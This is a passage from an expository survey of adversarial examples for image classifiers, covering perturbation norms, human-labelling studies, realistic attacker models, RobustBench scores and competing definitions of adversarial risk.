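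With an L0 budget, the program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, and its successful changes affected about 26 pixels on average. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand-made alterations on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand-made alterations on 88%. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 clean digits, so unclear originals do not explain these results.

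Tramèr and colleagues made these images in order to change the label people give them, so their success rates don't measure how often an ordinary attack changes that label by accident. But the images do show that a change within a budget of 0.3 can alter the label. A classifier defended against every change within that budget would therefore keep giving the old label to images that people now label differently.

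They demonstrated this on a classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, it would give the correct test label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time, so the proof, though correct, guarantees the wrong label for many of the altered images.

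For digits that the program had altered within a budget of 0.4 and people had then labelled differently, an ordinary network with no defence agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while five defended models agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Some of the defended models had trained against other norms or smaller budgets, so this didn't test what their designers had promised. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models against increasingly large L∞ changes, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose.

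In larger pictures, too, the size of a change doesn't determine whether it alters what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite an L∞ perturbation of 16/255 that made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. "Shower curtain" is one of ImageNet's categories, so a model that gave that label might be correct.

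### What people see in altered pictures

Sharif and colleagues tested the link between norms and human judgement in three online studies with 399 people. They showed different versions of the same pictures to separate groups and asked each person to sort 25 pictures into ten categories. If the groups disagreed about what a picture showed, its versions were not alike. The researchers did not ask people directly how similar two pictures were because they thought the answers would be hard to interpret, since pictures can be similar in many ways.

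One group saw unaltered pictures, and a second saw pictures altered to fool a network but not people. A third saw pictures with changes of similar or equal size, designed to fool both the network and people. For the digits, a member of the team made this third set by hand, with live feedback from the network. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. For these, a program raised or lowered the altered pictures' similarity to the originals as measured by SSIM, a score designed to agree with human judgements of image quality. The table gives the average share of pictures that people labelled correctly.

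| Norm and pictures | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L0 study, two sets of digits with almost the same amount of change had opposite effects on people. Those who saw the misleading digits were confident in their wrong answers (4.19 on a five-point scale). In the L∞ study, the attack meant to leave people unaffected still lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

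But these budgets are large for colour photographs. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 now standard for CIFAR-10, and an L2 change of 6 is twelve times the standard 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people. They also measured whether people gave the right label, which is closer to Goodfellow's concern than to imperceptibility, because someone can see that a picture has been tampered with and still label it correctly.

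*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reports that some viewers with limited time make mistakes on images made to fool machines. Sharif and colleagues note that this study allowed larger perturbations than most attacks use. A single value of ε can't account for how long people look at an image or whether they have a reason to look for a change, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that both affect whether people notice one.

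Norms can also wrongly assign a large size to changes that people hardly notice. Sharif and colleagues discuss a photograph of a dog that another team shifted and rotated slightly until a network classified it as a cat. The picture still looks like the same dog, but the change is larger than any budget in normal use would allow. At least 3,010 of the picture's 3,072 numbers changed, and at least one of them changed by 0.87 or more out of a possible 1.

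Replacing norms with a better measure of similarity is hard. The similarity measure SSIM gave a score of 0.95 out of 1 to a pair of portraits after someone had swapped the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, but only 0.87 to a portrait and a noisy copy of it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect distance is as hard as the original problem of building a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, any picture is always closer to every picture with the same label than to any picture with a different one, so we could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labeled example.

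### What real attackers have to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues focus on the attacker rather than the image. They describe five sets of rules for attackers, from strictest to loosest, and look for a realistic attacker who would have to follow each set.

Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an input and may make only changes that a person can't detect, even next to the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* looked for a real product or service whose attackers faced this limit and found no convincing case. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker whose subtle change fails can try a more obvious one. One case the paper considered was a licence plate altered so that traffic cameras misread it while police officers see nothing odd. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by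 mistake can contest it. A driver would do better with a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate in photographs, because that defeats human reviewers too.

The second rule lets the attacker make any change that preserves the content. It applies to the boxing pirates, and also to someone who harasses a particular person by posting intimate pictures of them and wants to get the pictures past an automatic filter. The victim has to remain recognisable, but the attacker can crop or discolour the picture in ways that anyone would notice.

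An attacker under the third rule can submit anything that looks like a genuine input to whoever is present. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from a building, where cameras check faces against a list and guards watch for suspicious behaviour without knowing who is banned. Any disguise will do if it passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. A perturbation has no useful starting point to be measured from, because nobody in the building compares the disguise with the face underneath. Gilmer and colleagues also consider a command to a voice assistant, hidden in a television advertisement. This example fits the third rule only if someone is in the room to hear it and the device doesn't reply out loud.

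Under the fourth rule, the input must deliver some content or payload. Spammers need to get an advertisement through, but they can write it from scratch. A malware author needs a program that still runs and does its damage, whatever it looks like. This allows a huge range of alterations, and some viruses already encrypt their payload and randomise the code that decrypts it. Gilmer and colleagues criticise two papers on defending malware detectors for assuming that the attacker would change only a few of the features the detector extracts from a file. Malware authors have no reason to keep that number low unless doing so helps them.

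The fifth rule does not restrict the input. For example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold up anything to the camera, since nobody is watching.

### The case for an unrealistic test

Gilmer and colleagues counted more than fifty papers on defences that used roughly the same test, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by up to ε under some norm. Of the five rules, this test is closest to the strictest, for which they could not find a real attacker.

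They also found the stop sign example, which is common in these papers, unconvincing. Making subtle stickers takes expertise, whereas anyone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also fall over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier to show that robustness within a norm ball may give little protection outside it. At the time, nobody had broken the classifier while staying within its norm ball, despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change background pixels by any amount but kept the digit and its immediate surroundings intact. The digits stayed readable, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically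 needed about six tries to cause an error.

Goodfellow is an author of that paper, but in a footnote he defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later help with security. In his lecture he calls the norm-ball test a "toy game" and the "drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient to study. The rules are clear, a computer can score the result, and defenders have found the game extremely difficult to win. He had hoped that a simple solution would also work on inputs beyond the norm ball. He concedes that the best defences so far have come from training directly for the test and haven't generalised. For example, an attacker can break Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier by switching from L∞ to L1.

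The website of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, lists more benefits. It cites studies that used such models to make networks easier to interpret or to adapt them to new tasks, and others in which robustness did extend to kinds of perturbation that the model had not trained on.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, give a newer argument for studying the toy game. After a decade of work, robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved, even though the problem is precise and progress is measurable. If researchers can't solve this problem, they see little hope for vaguer ones, such as stopping every harmful output from a language model. They describe robustness within a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

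The word "necessary" is right only if changes within the budget preserve the label. Tramèr, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, had already shown that with a budget of 0.4, a classifier that agreed with people about every altered digit would fail the test. If the budget is small enough, Rando and colleagues have a good argument for studying the problem, but it doesn't address Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about papers that present the same test as protection against real attackers.

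### The best score on CIFAR-10

The best-known version of the test uses CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. In late 2020, the top model classified 65.87% of the altered test images correctly, and a model trained by Mądry and colleagues classified 44.04% correctly. An undefended network classified 94.78% of the clean images correctly but none of the altered ones.

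*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 models that RobustBench listed for this test, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust, a large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of altered ones, which is the current best figure. The 98 models average 53.44% on altered images.

A robust accuracy of 75.28% means that AutoAttack found no change of at most eight steps per colour value that made the model misclassify about three-quarters of the test images. The model misclassified 6.4% of the unaltered images, so the attack caused errors on about another 18%. A stronger attack could lower the score but not raise it, so the score is an upper limit on the model's true robustness to changes of this size.

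This caution has a long history. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences were weaker than their designers had claimed. Four defences on the 2020 RobustBench leaderboard scored below 2% under AutoAttack. *RobustBench* invites researchers to submit attacks tailored to particular models, so that new defences do more than withstand AutoAttack.

It isn't clear that 100% accuracy on altered images is achievable, or even desirable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a model that reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10, about three points above the previous record. The researchers showed people the altered images that this model got wrong, and the people got many of them wrong too. The researchers concluded that such images are invalid because the attack had destroyed what they showed. Some may have been hard to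 recognise even before the attack, since Sharif and colleagues' participants got only 91% to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right.

The score is also weak evidence of how models do on other tasks or against other attackers. The models in Bunzel's comparison average 32.12% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, at the same budget. They average 46.69% on ImageNet at half the budget. None of these tests includes a sticker, a rotated picture or a repainted background.

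Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.5% of them correctly, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust model. Goodfellow suggests choosing the model that is most accurate on the expected mix of clean and adversarial inputs. If the undefended classifier gets every adversarial image wrong, the robust model is more accurate overall when more than about 7% of inputs are adversarial.

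That calculation assumes attackers stay within 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. The most robust model fails on about one picture in 16 under this "test set attack", while the best undefended model fails on about one in 200.

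## What counts as an incorrect output

RobustBench counts a model's answer to an altered picture as an error when it differs from the original picture's label. Other possible tests give the same result for the panda with its faint pattern, but for other inputs the tests give different results about whether the attack worked. Some disputes about robustness are therefore about which test to use.

### Three tests

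*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare the model's answer with. In the table, h gives the model's answer for an input and c gives the correct label. The clean input is x, and x′ is the input after the attacker has changed it within the budget.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | A success is a real mistake provided that |
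|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the model was right about x, and x′ has the same correct label as x |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | x′ has the same correct label as x |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | (no assumption needed) |

Under the last definition, the attacker has to push the input into the error region, which is the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong. Some papers call the risk under this definition "exact-in-the-ball" and the risk under the corrupted-instance definition "constant-in-the-ball".

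Prediction change is a convenient criterion because it needs no labels. According to Diochnos and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues used it for their ostrich pictures. But it also counts an attack as successful when the attack corrects the model's mistake, as the experiment with universal perturbations did. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out a related flaw. A network that always gives the same wrong answer looks perfectly robust because its prediction never changes.

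The corrupted-instance definition, which Mądry and colleagues used, avoids both problems because it compares the model's answer with a true label. However, that label belongs to the original input. If the perturbation changes what the input shows, the model's answer may be right for x′ and still be counted as incorrect.

If the model classifies the clean input correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label, then h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so the three definitions agree. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the definitions nearly equivalent in practice, because good classifiers are usually right and most experiments use small perturbations.

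Only the error-region definition always identifies a mistake about the input the model received. However, it requires someone to know the correct label of an input that didn't exist until the attacker made it. Wang and colleagues chose the corrupted-instance definition for this reason. Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default. They accept that the other two definitions can serve as approximations when the new label is unknown, but they want to keep the definition of an error separate from the method of estimating it.

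Apart from its convenience, the corrupted-instance definition suits inputs that are evidence about something the attacker hasn't changed. Under this definition, the classifier must find the true label of the original when it can see only a corrupted version. If someone edits a CT scan to erase a tumour, "no tumour" correctly describes the edited picture, but the patient still has the tumour, and the doctor wants to know about the patient. The error-region definition suits inputs that are themselves the thing to be classified. If a spammer rewrites an advertisement until it is an ordinary personal letter, the filter should let the letter through, whatever the first draft said.

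### A worked example

Suppose every input is a single number x. The correct label is 1 when x is 0 or more, and 0 otherwise. A model has learned a cutoff of 0.1 instead of 0, so it wrongly answers 0 when x is at least 0 but less than 0.1. The attacker may change x by up to 0.2. The table also includes a perfect model, whose cutoff is 0.

| Model | x | x′ | h(x) | c(x) | h(x′) | c(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
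|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | success | success | success |
| Cutoff at 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no | success |
| Perfect | 0.1 | −0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | success | success | no |

The attacker can move the input from 0.25 to 0.05, where the model outputs 0 but the correct label is still 1. This is the ordinary case, and every definition counts the output as incorrect.

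From −0.15, the attacker can reach any point between −0.35 and 0.05. The model outputs 0 throughout that range, so no x′ changes its output or makes it differ from the original label. But at 0.05 the correct label is 1, so the model's output is wrong. Only the error-region definition counts this as a success.

The perfect model changes its answer between 0.1 and −0.05 because the correct label changes. Nobody can make this model give a wrong answer, yet two of the definitions record a successful attack on it. (The altered digits that people relabeled in Tramèr and colleagues' study are the same case with real images.)

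### How far the definitions can diverge

Diochnos and colleagues looked for a learning problem in which the choice of definition makes a large difference. Their problem can be pictured as a lamp with 100 switches, each set on or off at random. The lamp lights only if every switch on a hidden list is on. The model uses its own list to predict whether the lamp is lit. The size of a change is the number of switches the attacker flips, and the model's robustness is the average number of flips an attack needs to succeed.

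The learning algorithm starts with all 100 switches on the model's list and crosses off any switch that is off in a training example where the lamp is lit. If the hidden list has 20 switches, the lamp lights in only about one in a million random settings. The 7,232 training examples almost never include such a setting, so all 100 switches stay on the model's list. The model then predicts "unlit" for practically every input and is wrong only about once in a million random settings.

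In a typical setting, about 10 of the 20 switches that matter are off, as are about 40 of the other 80. An attacker who turns on those 10 lights the lamp, but the model still predicts "unlit", because it predicts "lit" only when all 100 switches are on. The attack therefore takes about 10 flips under the error-region definition. The other definitions require the model to predict "lit", which takes about 50 flips, so the same model looks five times as robust under them.

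Diochnos and colleagues proved bounds for this problem and checked them by simulation, averaging over 500 runs for each length of the hidden list. In the table, |h| is the number of switches on the model's list and |c| is the number on the hidden list.

| Definition | Average number of flips needed |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | exactly \|h\|/2 + 2^(−\|h\|) |
| Corrupted instance | between \|h\|/4 and \|h\| + 1/2 |
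| Error region | between 1/16 of the shorter list and the shorter list plus 1, or infinite if the lists are identical |

The gap can be avoided even for lamps. They also tried an algorithm that never makes the model's list longer than the hidden one. With this algorithm, the three results were almost the same when the hidden list had 20 or more switches.

The lamp problem violates the assumption that small changes don't alter the correct label, since ten flips out of 100 are enough to light the lamp. It shows that the definitions aren't interchangeable in general, though they may still differ little for a photograph whose colour values change by 8 steps out of 255.

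### Adversarial risk

Each of these definitions leads to its own version of adversarial risk, which is the chance that a randomly drawn clean input has a successful adversarial example within the budget:

Risk(ε) = Pr[ some x′ within ε of x counts as a success ]

The formula requires only that such an x′ exist. Finding one may take more computing power than anyone has, so an actual attack gives a lower bound on the risk. When the budget is zero, the corrupted-instance and error-region versions of the risk equal the model's ordinary error rate, while the prediction-change version is zero.

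Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a stricter version that judges the model against a reference classifier g, which for pictures is human vision. A perturbation of permitted size counts as adversarial only if the model agrees with g on the clean input, g gives the altered input the same label, and the model gives it a different one. They treat inputs the model already got wrong as ordinary errors.

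To see how much the versions differ, suppose the inputs in the threshold example are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the budget is still 0.2, and the reference is the correct label.

| Measure | Cutoff at 0.1 | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | 5% | 0% |
| Prediction-change risk | 20% | 20% |
| Corrupted-instance risk | 20% | 20% |
| Error-region risk | 25% | 0% |
| Suggala and colleagues' version | 10% | 0% |

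Prediction-change and corrupted-instance risk can't tell the perfect model from the flawed one here.

Suggala and colleagues were responding to several papers that had argued a model can't be both highly accurate and highly robust, although people seem to manage both when they look at pictures. If two inputs lie closer together than ε and have different correct labels, a model that is right about both must change its answer somewhere between them. The usual definitions treat that change as a failure of robustness. Improving the model's accuracy can therefore lower its measured robustness without making it any easier to fool.

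Suggala and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears under the stricter definition. A Bayes optimal classifier, which gives every input its most probable label, minimizes the combination of ordinary and adversarial risk if the reference classifier is also Bayes optimal. Under the usual definition, the same result holds only if practically no input lies within ε of another whose most probable label is different.

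They checked this second result on artificial data. The inputs came from two squares whose nearest edges were 2 units apart, and 30% of the labels in each square were the opposite of the majority's, so no classifier could get an error rate below 30%. When they trained linear classifiers against perturbations of up to 1 unit, half the gap, the error rate stayed at 30%, but it could rise with larger perturbations.

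The stricter definition excludes cases that were never mistakes, but many real mistakes remain, including the panda. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose error rate is within 2 percentage points of the best possible and whose adversarial risk is at least 95%, even under their own definition. The classifier puts tiny weights on many irrelevant inputs, and the attacker shifts all of those inputs in the harmful direction at once, as in the earlier example of the 784-pixel digit.

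The choice of definition also affects what it means to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable. For inputs made of 10,000 random bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that for any model with a 1% error rate, changing about 117 bits is enough to move half of all inputs into its error region, and changing about 234 is enough for 99%. The proof assumes that the model already makes some errors, so it doesn't apply to a perfect model. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe another proof, by Shafahi and colleagues, that uses prediction change and covers perfect models too. But a perfect model changes its prediction only when the correct label changes, so for that model the theorem shows that inputs with different labels lie close together, not that the model makes mistakes.

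Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, found no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, even for problems with two labels and an L2 budget. The versions they compare all belong to the corrupted-instance family and differ in how they describe the attacker. In one, the attacker chooses the worst point near each input. In others, the attacker moves inputs by a fixed rule, moves them by a partly random rule, or shifts the whole distribution of inputs without moving any input by more than ε. They prove that these versions are equivalent under certain conditions on the input space and the model.

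The formula can fail to define a number, because the set of points within ε of a region may be so irregular that standard probability theory assigns it no probability. A common fix is to add the points at the edge of the set, but this can let the attacker go very slightly over budget. Pydi and Jog report that carelessness about such details has led to incorrect proofs. The problem doesn't arise when testing a model on digital pictures, because only finitely many such pictures exist, but many of the general theorems are about continuous spaces, where it can arise.

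### What papers from 2025 and 2026 use

Recent papers mostly compare the model's output with the true label of the original input, although they don't always state the definition that way. *SDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating robustness, uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which the model's top-scoring label for x′ must differ from the true label of x. This definition doesn't require the model to have classified x correctly.

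*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires that the model's first answer be correct and that the answer then change. This is the corrupted-instance definition restricted to inputs that the model initially gets right, although the formula looks like prediction change. Mu and Lim likewise describe a prediction that flips from correct to incorrect.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) defines an adversarial example as the result of the smallest change that makes the model's prediction incorrect. It adds that many applications also require the change to be invisible to people, so that the content stays the same. The paper's model returns a score and the coordinates of an object in the scan. Predicted coordinates are rarely exact, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as incorrect. The three tests were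 written for labels and don't specify that threshold.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, use one test to define an adversarial perturbation and another to score models. Their definition requires that the altered input be valid, keep its true label, and be misclassified by the model. Their robust accuracy, however, is the share of inputs for which the model gives the original's true label under every permitted change, which they note measures "stability rather than correctness". If a permitted change turns a picture of a rose hip into a picture of something else, it is not an adversarial perturbation, but correctly labelling the new picture still lowers the model's robust accuracy.

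They solve this by keeping the score and changing the limit. Instead of using a norm, they measure how far a change moves the picture towards training pictures from other classes. Blur or noise can then be large and still fall within the limit, while a change towards another class reaches it quickly. If the new limit excluded every label-changing perturbation, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions would agree about everything within it.

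Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, lays out all three definitions in a "definition zoo" and warns that researchers who confuse them end up with claims that only seem to contradict each other. Liu leaves the error-region definition out of the analysis and derives a formula that connects the other two. Let A be the model's accuracy on clean inputs and A* the share of inputs on which its answer stays the same after a perturbation. If the data and the model are both unbiased, meaning that each label is equally common, the share of altered inputs that still get the original's true label is

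A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*)

With two labels, the first term covers right answers that stay the same, and the second covers wrong answers that the perturbation happens to correct. If a perturbation changes 80% of a model's answers, a model with 90% clean accuracy scores 26%, while one with 60% clean accuracy scores 44%. The formula is reasonable for noise that changes right and wrong answers equally often, but an attacker would leave the wrong answers alone, so it doesn't show that models with higher clean accuracy are less accurate under a deliberate attack.

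Researchers also have to decide what to do with inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues calculate the attack's success rate only on inputs that the model first labeled correctly. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the accuracy after the attack is then

accuracy after attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

The accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench falls from 93.6% to 75.28% under attack. The attack's success rate is 19.6%, but the model's error rate on altered pictures is 24.7%, because the error rate includes pictures that the model got wrong before the attack.

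### Who decides what is correct

In an experiment, somebody has to supply the values of the function c. For pictures, that has usually meant human labelers. Suggala and colleagues treat human vision itself as the reference. Goodfellow disagrees, arguing that the reference is correct behaviour, and that human labelers are only the best available approximation to it. People make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, and he would like to build a machine that is harder to fool than a person.

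One of his examples is the dhole, a wild dog that is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Many people can't recognize one. If a labeler calls a dhole a fox and the model calls it a dhole, the model is right. An attack that then changes the model's answer to "fox" causes an error, even though the model now agrees with the labeler.

Goodfellow's definition is better, because if human judgement is the standard, the humans can't be wrong. But researchers can't test against correctness directly. They have to use a stand-in, such as the dataset's label or the majority judgement of a group of viewers, and the result depends on which one they use.

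The formal definitions also assume that each input has exactly one correct label, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state explicitly. Some inputs are too ambiguous to have one. Diochnos and colleagues mention images that researchers made to fool people who had little time to look, and remark that many viewers could plausibly have answered "I do not know". In the artificial data with two squares, the label is partly random, so a model can give the most probable answer and still be wrong.

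A different difficulty arises when the training labels come from one source and the reference standard from another. For example, a hospital might train a model on biopsy results but judge its robustness by what radiologists see in the scans. Suggala and colleagues show that if the reference classifier is not Bayes optimal, the trade-off they had removed between accuracy and robustness returns. In the hospital's case, training for accuracy pushes the model to agree with the biopsy results, while training for robustness pushes it to agree with the radiologists, even where they are wrong.

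For some tasks, human perception can't serve as the standard. One of the datasets in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments contains 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the model has to identify which generator made each picture. The correct label comes from a record of the picture's origin, so two identical files could in principle have different labels. If an attacker alters a picture that Midjourney made, Midjourney still made the original, however large the alteration. For malicious software, the correct label depends on what the program does when it runs. For a language model, the standard may be a policy about what it should refuse to write.

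### Targeted and untargeted errors

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong output. Goodfellow gives the example of someone who wants to get into a secure building by fooling its face-recognition system. The system has to identify the intruder as a specific person who is allowed in, since mistaking the intruder for a stranger wouldn't be enough.

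An error can hurt the defender without helping the attacker. A building's owner may want the system to identify every face correctly, but most misidentifications don't help an intruder. Counting all of them therefore overstates the risk of a break-in, while counting only successful impersonations leaves out most of the system's mistakes. In the stop-sign experiment with random cropping, one classifier misclassified the sign every time but gave the attacker's target label only 60% of the time.

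Papers often don't mention the distinction because they study only one kind of attack. *SDM* is about untargeted attacks and simply calls the results "adversarial examples". A score for untargeted attacks counts all errors equally, whether the model mistakes a dog for another breed or for a toaster.

A targeted attack also needs a rule for choosing the wrong label to aim for. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define the risk for each pair of original and target labels, then average it over all the original labels for one target, or over all pairs. When measuring success for a target, they left out pictures that already belonged to the target class or that the model assigned to it before the attack. Some targets needed much larger changes than others, so an average can hide a target that is hard to reach.

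They also prove that, as the number of pixels grows, forcing a chosen label requires hardly more change than the proof shows is enough to cause any error. The proof assumes that every label covers at least a fixed share of all possible images and that images are spread smoothly. Their own measurements cast doubt on the second assumption, so their experiments at different resolutions are better evidence.

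Under the error-region definition, an attacker can turn a true 0 into a false 1 only if the model already answers 1 for some input whose correct label is 0. The model with its cutoff at 0.1 never does this. An attacker can still move an input from −0.05 to 0.12 and get the answer 1. The other two tests, prediction change and corrupted instance, count this as a success, but the error-region definition does not, because 1 is the correct label for 0.12.

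### Attacks that fail

Under the formal definitions above, x′ is an adversarial example only if the model gives an incorrect answer. Goodfellow's definition depends on the attacker's aim, so it also includes failed attempts. He argues that otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 1, and no defence could lower it.

The argument holds for that statistic, but researchers can measure robustness without it. Adversarial risk is a share of clean inputs, not of adversarial examples, so it can take any value from 0 to 1 even when the definition of an adversarial example requires success.

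Goodfellow's usage is more practical when an attacker makes an input for one model and submits it to another. Under the stricter usage, an altered digit that fools only the first model is an adversarial example only for that model, and nobody can tell which digits these are without running both models. It is simpler to call all the altered digits adversarial examples and say which ones succeeded. Diochnos and colleagues use a separate term, "adversarial instance", for an altered input whose label is unknown or irrelevant.

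The disadvantage is that clumsy attempts count too. If someone adds random noise to a thousand pictures in the hope of fooling a model, and the model gets five wrong, its error rate on these adversarial examples is 0.5%. The rate is low mainly because the attack is weak. An error rate on adversarial examples therefore means little unless the researcher also names the attack.

A success can also occur without an attack. Muthukumar and colleagues note that, under their definition, a perturbation of zero is adversarial if the model already gets the clean input wrong. Anyone using the model may not have noticed the mistake. Under a definition that requires deliberate design, such an input is at most an ordinary error until someone picks it out and submits it because the model gets it wrong.

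## What makes an input deliberate

Verbal definitions of an adversarial example usually mention design, but the formulas leave it out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary has specifically designed to force errors. Under its formula, x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within ε of a natural input x and the model misclassifies it. The formula has no condition on who made x′ or why, so dust on a camera lens could produce one. Goodfellow, who has pressed hardest for a definition based on intention, co-wrote the paper.

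### Formulas without an attacker

Carlini and colleagues give two common measures of robustness. Here f(x′) is the model's output, y is the correct label and D is a measure of distance:

worst-case loss = average over (x, y) of the largest L(f(x′), y) with D(x, x′) < ε

minimum distance = average over (x, y) of the smallest D(x, x′) at which f(x′) ≠ y

Worst-case loss is the loss on the most harmful input within the perturbation budget around each clean input. Minimum distance is the distance from a clean input to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. In both, a mathematical search for an extreme input replaces the attacker.

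This is useful even when nobody expects an attack. Suppose a system fails under one in a billion random conditions. The chance that a million random tests reveal the fault is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

so testers will almost certainly conclude that the system never fails. A deliberate search might find the fault. If a powerful attacker searches and finds nothing, Carlini and colleagues argue, the system is unlikely to fail through bad luck either. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose worst-case behaviour is worth knowing even if no one would try to make it crash.

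The argument covers only accidents that fall within the limits of the search. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 may still fail when snow covers a sign. Worst-case measures also don't reflect how common failures are. If one model fails on a single neighbour of a picture and another fails on half of the neighbours, both count as failing on that picture, although accidents will affect the second model far more often.

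The verbal definition doesn't require a perturbation budget, so it covers disguises, cropped boxing streams and attacks that fail. But whether an input is adversarial then depends on its history, so no program can determine this from the file alone.

If the definition doesn't require intention, the formulas can also cover an ordinary picture that a model gets wrong before anyone alters it. *Facial Attributes* (2018) calls such a picture a "natural adversarial image" if the model would get it right after an imperceptible change. The holiday photograph of the husky would be one of these.

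### Noise, shifted data, hard pictures and designed ones

Four kinds of input can cause the same wrong answer.

| Input | Where it comes from | Did anyone choose it because the model might fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Chance, such as grain from a camera sensor in dim light | No |
| Shifted data | Conditions that differ from the training data, such as snow on road signs | No |
| Naturally hard input that someone collected | An ordinary photograph that a researcher kept because a model got it wrong | Yes, after someone took it |
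| Designed input | A calculated perturbation, a disguise or a staged photograph | Yes, while making it |

The coin-toss comparison showed that random noise rarely does as much damage as a calculated pattern of the same size. Shifted data can do a lot of damage, but the people who produce it may not know that a model is involved.

The collected pictures are the difficult case. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set, ImageNet-A, from unmodified photographs in 200 ImageNet categories. They downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They discarded a picture if either version labeled any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx,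 could appear, and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures, of which 8,925 remained after the classifier test and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and they chose 80 of those.

The finished set has 7,500 pictures. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, labeled about 2% correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of standard ImageNet pictures in the same categories correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, but their evaluators were graduate students, and the students who built the set had memorised the categories.

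Training against small perturbations didn't help. The researchers' normally trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and an adversarially trained model scored 1.68%. Robustness within a norm ball and accuracy on these pictures therefore appear to be separate problems, at least for networks of that kind.

Later models classify the pictures much more accurately. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% accuracy for its largest model, which was trained on billions of captioned pictures. So a picture is "naturally hard" only for certain models, and an unchanged collection of hard pictures can become an ordinary test set as models improve.

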